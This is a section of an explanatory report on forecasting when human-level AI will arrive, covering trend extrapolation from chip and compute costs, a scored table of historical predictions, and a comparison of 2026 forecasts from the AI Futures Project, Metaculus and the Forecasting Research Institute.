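These errors shift a predicted date surprisingly little. If the price-performance of AI chips rises by 49 percent a year, an error of a factor of 2.6 moves the date by only 2.4 years. Random shocks of this size therefore can't explain why forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same, and it puts no limit on how far improvement can go. It would not have predicted the slowdown from one doubling of chip density every two years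 to the one every seven in imec's roadmap.

CSET's *AI and Compute* shows how to tell in advance that rising costs will break a trend. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. CSET calculated that if this continued and computing got no cheaper, a single model would cost more than the entire annual output of the United States by June 2026. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027, because this would supply half a doubling a year while the trend required three and a half. Growth necessarily slowed long before these dates.

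### The record of named predictions

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score than forecasts of prices, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived. Several of the forecasts in the next table appear in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's methods.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
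| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any work a person can | By 1985 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Human-level AI | Late 2020s | Open |
| Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind | About 2000 | Human-level AI | Late 2020s | Open |
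| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | Open, and since revised |

Both dates that have passed were too early. This is weak evidence against the other dates, because until the event happens, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar weakness in a larger collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade the forecaster was writing in. Such forecasts may reflect how far ahead people are comfortable predicting. Kurzweil has kept the same date for a quarter of a century, while Moravec postponed his by thirty years and Cotra moved hers ten years earlier. Keeping a fixed date makes Kurzweil's forecast easy to test, and that date is now close.

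### The forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts span more than twenty years, but they refer to different events. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo predicts an "Automated Coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about a "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI. A single system meets the weaker definition by passing a set of written tests and playing a video game. The stronger definition requires harder tests, including assembling a model car.

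The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). In its June 2026 report, a system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
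| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows are earlier than they would be without the condition. The institute's median expert gives an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, so the median without the condition must be later than 2050.

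Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in definition. An AI can replace programmers without outperforming the best lawyers, teachers and managers, whereas a test that requires success in every occupation is not met until AI succeeds in the last one. The model car is a further obstacle because robotics may progress more slowly than software.

The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about what happens after the first of these events. The original AI Futures model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective computing an Automated Coder would need. If research then speeds itself up, AI could automate the other occupations within a few years. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's 2028 date could still expect AGI around 2050, but only by assuming that the need for experiments, data or practical experience will delay AGI for two decades after AI can program. Shah and colleagues give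 no point estimate. They call the timing highly uncertain, but consider powerful AI by 2030 plausible enough to justify preparing safety measures that developers could apply quickly.

The forecasts closest to the present also change fastest. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, a large shift for an event then less than four years away. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

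Moore's Law has little influence on the earliest of these dates. A forecaster who expects chips to stop improving in the 2030s should make the 2047 and 2050 dates considerably later but barely change the date for an Automated Coder.
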